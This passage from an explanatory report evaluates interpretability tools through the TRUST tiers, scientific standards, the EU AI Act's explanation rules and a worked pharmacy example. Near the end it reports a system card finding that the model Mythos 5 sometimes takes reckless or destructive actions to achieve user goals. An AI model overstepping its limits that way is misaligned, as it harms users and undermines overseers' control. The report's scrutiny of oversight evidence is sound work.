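Filings have the strictest column because the people who rely on them can't easily check them. A job applicant who receives a wrong explanation can't run the model to test it, and she may drop a complaint that she would have won. An official who reads the company's documentation has much the same problem. A bad release can do more harm than a bad filing, but complaints will probably expose it eventually.

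### The five tiers of TRUST

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes TRUST, a framework that grades interpretation methods on five tiers. Each tier is meant to require stronger independent evidence than the one before.

1. **Foundations.** The model predicts well, including for important subgroups. The explanation matches the model's internal logic and is relevant to a particular user's task.
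2. **Expert grounding.** Independent experts review the findings, preferably without knowing which ones are negative controls. The findings come in a form that the experts already use.
3. **Shared understanding.** Similar inputs produce similar explanations, and everyone understands the words in the same way. "Bias" may mean a systematic error to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator.
4. **Transfer.** The method works on at least dozens of varied tasks, and it recovers the right answer in controlled tests where researchers know it.
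5. **Prospective validation.** The findings lead to a new experiment or intervention, and it succeeds.

The main example is the iterative random forest, or iRF. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. iRF trains the forest several times, each time favouring the inputs that mattered most in the previous round. When two inputs lie on the same path through a tree, the method treats them as interacting. It repeats the analysis on resampled data and keeps only the interactions that reappear consistently.

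One study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, used a version of iRF to find genes that affect the mass of the heart's left ventricle. The software searched more than a billion candidates. Cardiovascular biologists then reviewed its findings alongside mid-ranked and random interactions, without knowing which were which. These controls matter because an expert can think of a plausible explanation for almost any pair of genes. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five genes and interactions that iRF had suggested.

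The pharmacy could copy the blinded review cheaply by mixing an agent's real diagnoses with diagnoses of behaviours that the model doesn't have, and asking pharmacists to rate them all. The laboratory result is encouraging, but four successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%. Sanchez and Yu also count a study of fruit fly embryos towards the fifth tier, because published experiments supported 80% of the 20 interactions that iRF ranked highest. That is a good check on accuracy, but it isn't prospective.

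Even iRF was rated "robust", the top grade, on only three tiers. It was "partial" on expert grounding, because there are too many candidates for biologists to review, and on transfer, because it needs testing on more datasets. The three other methods did worse. CD-T, which finds circuits in language models, is the closest to a commercial interpretability tool. Urologists reviewed its readings of a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, and the words it highlighted were relevant to the diagnosis. But a circuit shows how information moves through the model, not a medical reason for the model's output. CD-T was partial on four tiers and had no evidence on the fifth.

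Bin Yu co-authored the papers behind all four methods, so these grades are self-assessments, though not flattering ones. They also show that a method can do well on a higher tier without fully meeting the lower ones. Generative Causal Testing predicts which ideas activate a region of the brain, has a language model write a story about them and checks the prediction in a scanner. It was graded robust on the fifth tier but only partial on the first four. A supplier that advertises "tier 5" may therefore not have fully met the easier requirements.

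TRUST is a useful checklist, particularly for its blinded review and prospective tests. But it grades a method in general, while a buyer has to judge one product for one decision. It has no numerical pass marks, and none of its tiers requires comparing decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it.

In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) also borrows from medicine, but from how doctors diagnose patients rather than how regulators validate tests. One of the scheme's five diagnostic layers is complete, one is partly developed and three are still conceptual.

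### Three scientific standards

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism even after small changes, and predictive if it specifies what the model will do under new conditions.

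They illustrate the difference with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish nouns have a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose an engineer finds a neuron that causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron may detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it may detect men, in which case it isn't. Repeating the analysis on the training data won't show which is right, because both explanations fit all of it. The engineer can tell them apart by testing a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, for which they predict different results.

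Lee and colleagues score four families of methods. Concept bottleneck models have to base their predictions on a list of concepts chosen by experts. Attention methods show how much weight a model gives to each word.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
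| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The scores are broad judgements, not measurements, and some depend on what a researcher repeats. For example, a probe may give nearly the same results every time on the same data but, like the deception probes, do much worse on other datasets. The "no" for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is easier to defend because many features disappear when the random seed changes.

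A buyer should use the score for a tool's family to decide which evidence to request first, not to reject the tool. Rakuten's filter for personal data uses both SAE features and probes, and it worked well on the company's real messages. Suppliers of SAEs should start with evidence of repeatability, and suppliers of probes with results on new data.

### What the EU AI Act requires of an explanation

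Two provisions of the EU AI Act could lead a company to use an interpretability tool. Both concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Annex IV covers the technical documentation that a provider, the company that develops the system, must prepare for the authorities. Article 86 covers the obligations of a deployer, the company that uses the system, to the people it makes decisions about.

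The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation that describes the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms and assesses the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports, the metrics it used for accuracy and robustness, an argument that its performance metrics are appropriate, and the system's accuracy for the groups it is meant for. These figures describe the AI system, so a provider could report that its model ranks applicants with 90% accuracy, add a circuit diagram as the general logic, and leave out any evidence that the diagram is correct.

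The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't cover critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, a recital (an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law) describes decisions "based mainly" on the system's output. An employer might therefore argue that it owes no explanation if a recruiter gave the model's score little weight.

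Article 86 contains no test of accuracy or fidelity. A court could decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful, but the applicant would first have to find out that it was false. An explanation of the decision's main elements also doesn't have to describe the model's internals. An employer could explain which qualifications it required and how the score affected the shortlist without using an interpretability tool.

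*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July but left the wording of both provisions unchanged. The duty to prepare the documentation now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the Act generally from 2 August 2026 and does not postpone Article 86. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so applicants may not be able to use the Article 86 right in practice before December 2027.

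Three other changes affect buyers and suppliers of interpretability tools:

- Small and mid-sized companies can submit the Annex IV information on a simplified form.
- A company that supplies tools "used or integrated" in a high-risk system has to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider, and breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The rule probably covers a probe that runs inside the product. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that engineers used once during development.
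- The EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to explain their systems, and can fine them for incorrect or misleading replies. It mainly supervises companies that build a product on their own general-purpose model, and very large online platforms and search engines.

The AI Office's power to fine companies comes closest to a requirement that explanations be true, but it includes no numerical threshold. Technical standards could supply one, but they are late, which the EU gives as one reason for the new dates. Until they arrive, Annex IV requires providers to describe how they met the Act's requirements without them. A careful provider could include its tool's error report in that description.

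Mahale's filing rule would require most defensible analyses to agree. Mahale tested it on two kinds of statement. The first was for the people who oversee the system in use, based on Annex IV and the Act's rules on human oversight. The second was for people affected by a decision, based on Article 86. Each was written at three levels of detail, and all six versions failed the rule.

### Objections to strict tests

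Interpretability is a young field, and tests like these could stall it. The column for release decisions requires 87 diagnoses from an AI agent. At the rate a Silico subscription allows, those would take nine to 17 weeks, before any trial with staff. The heart study appeared in 2025, seven years after iRF's developers published the method. If suppliers had to pass every tier of TRUST before selling anything, almost no tools would be on sale.

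This is a good argument for varying the required evidence by use, as the table does. A supplier can sell a tool for suggesting hypotheses after testing it with about ten false premises and comparing it with the script, then use the income to pay for stronger evidence. The EU offers a sensible model by giving small companies simpler forms while requiring the same level of protection. Some good tools will still take longer to be used in release decisions, which is a drawback.

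Mahale argues that measuring agreement takes little compute compared with the search that produced the circuits. That is true for a supplier that has already run the search under many settings, but a supplier that ran it only once must still run most of the searches before it can measure agreement.

Another objection is that weak evidence is better than none when the only alternative is behavioural testing. Lee and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut. In their example, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two. But researchers discovered this through behavioural testing, by hiding a sentence and testing again. A later study found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use the shortcut.

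Weak evidence can still help if the buyer knows how weak it is. Suppose that ten of every 100 models that pass the pharmacy's ordinary tests have a serious fault.

| Tool | Faulty models cleared | Sound models cleared | Share of cleared models that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 60% of faults, raises false alarms on 20% of sound models | 4 | 72 | 5% |
| Finds 20% of faults, raises false alarms on 20% of sound models | 8 | 72 | 10% |

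The first tool is mediocre but halves the risk. The second provides no information, because it flags faulty and sound models equally often. Without controls, the pharmacy can't tell which one it has bought. Weak evidence can also do harm. For example, agents that used honesty steering found fewer hidden behaviours than agents that only chatted with the model.

If an untested tool reports a fault, the pharmacy should spend a day asking the model questions that would reveal it. If the tool reports no fault, the pharmacy should run the same tests it would have run without the tool.

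Finally, developers already cite interpretability findings in their release reports, which might suggest that the evidence is good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describing the models' abilities and risks. Its summary of the alignment assessment begins with behavioural tests, which put Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. It then reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive".

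That summary depends little on the interpretability finding. The evidence for the ranking and the reckless actions would be the same without it, because both come from watching what the model did. The finding also makes the model look worse, so Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate it. Anthropic would need far stronger evidence to argue that the model was safe to release because its activations showed no sign of wrongdoing.

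"Aware" is also a strong word for this kind of evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web page about the methods Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, lists SAE features with labels such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If Anthropic used similar features for Mythos 5, they may show that the model represents an action as wrong, but a feature's label can't settle whether that amounts to awareness.

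Outsiders have started to examine these reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but does not evaluate the models directly. Such a review can establish whether outsiders could check a finding, but the finding itself still needs to be checked.

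### A worked example

Suppose a supplier offers the pharmacy an AI agent that explains why a model leaves out warnings. The agent reports that the pharmacy's model responds to prescription drugs but not to which drugs are paired, and that the cause is in the early layers. The supplier and the pharmacy then collect the following evidence, which is invented for this example.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
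| Repeat runs with defensible settings | 47 of 50 agree about prescription drugs; 31 of 50 agree about early layers |
| False premises | 1 false finding in 20, and none in the first ten |
| Planted faults | Found in all 17 copies that drop half of the necessary warnings, but in only 9 of 17 that drop one in 20 |
| New questions | The model leaves out the warning for 164 of 200 dangerous pairs sold without a prescription, and for 6 of 200 that include a prescription drug |
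| Speed | Engineers confirm their first real fault in two days, compared with three using the script |
| Trial with release staff | No better than the script |
| Error report | Complete, including the number of hypotheses tried |
| Outside replication | None |

The tool is good enough for **suggesting hypotheses** because it meets every minimum in the first column. Its report led the engineers to a serious fault, which they could confirm by asking questions.

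The evidence doesn't yet justify the pharmacy's plan to fine-tune the model on pairs of drugs sold without a prescription. The pharmacy still has to run the remaining controls and compare a copy trained on those pairs with a copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. Both copies should be tested on new questions, with answers marked by pharmacists who didn't write the training answers. If the copy trained on the pairs misses clearly fewer warnings, the pharmacy has good reason to use the tool to guide training. The claim about early layers doesn't matter here because the pharmacy is changing the training data, not editing layers directly.

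**The pharmacy should not use the tool to support a release.** It has decided that dropping one in 20 necessary warnings is unacceptable, and the tool misses nearly half of the models with that fault. The tool also made a false finding on the 20 controls and did no better than the script in the trial, and no outside group has replicated its results. If it reports no fault in the next version, the release team should give that report no weight.

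The evidence is not strong enough to justify filing an explanation. Only 62% of runs support the claim about early layers, so the pharmacy should leave it out of any filing. The claim about prescription drugs is more stable, but no outsider has reproduced it, and nobody has tested whether the explanation helps its readers.

The pharmacy should buy the tool for its engineers and hold back the current version of its model. The 164 missing warnings are enough to justify holding it back, even if everything the tool reported about the model's internals turned out to be wrong.
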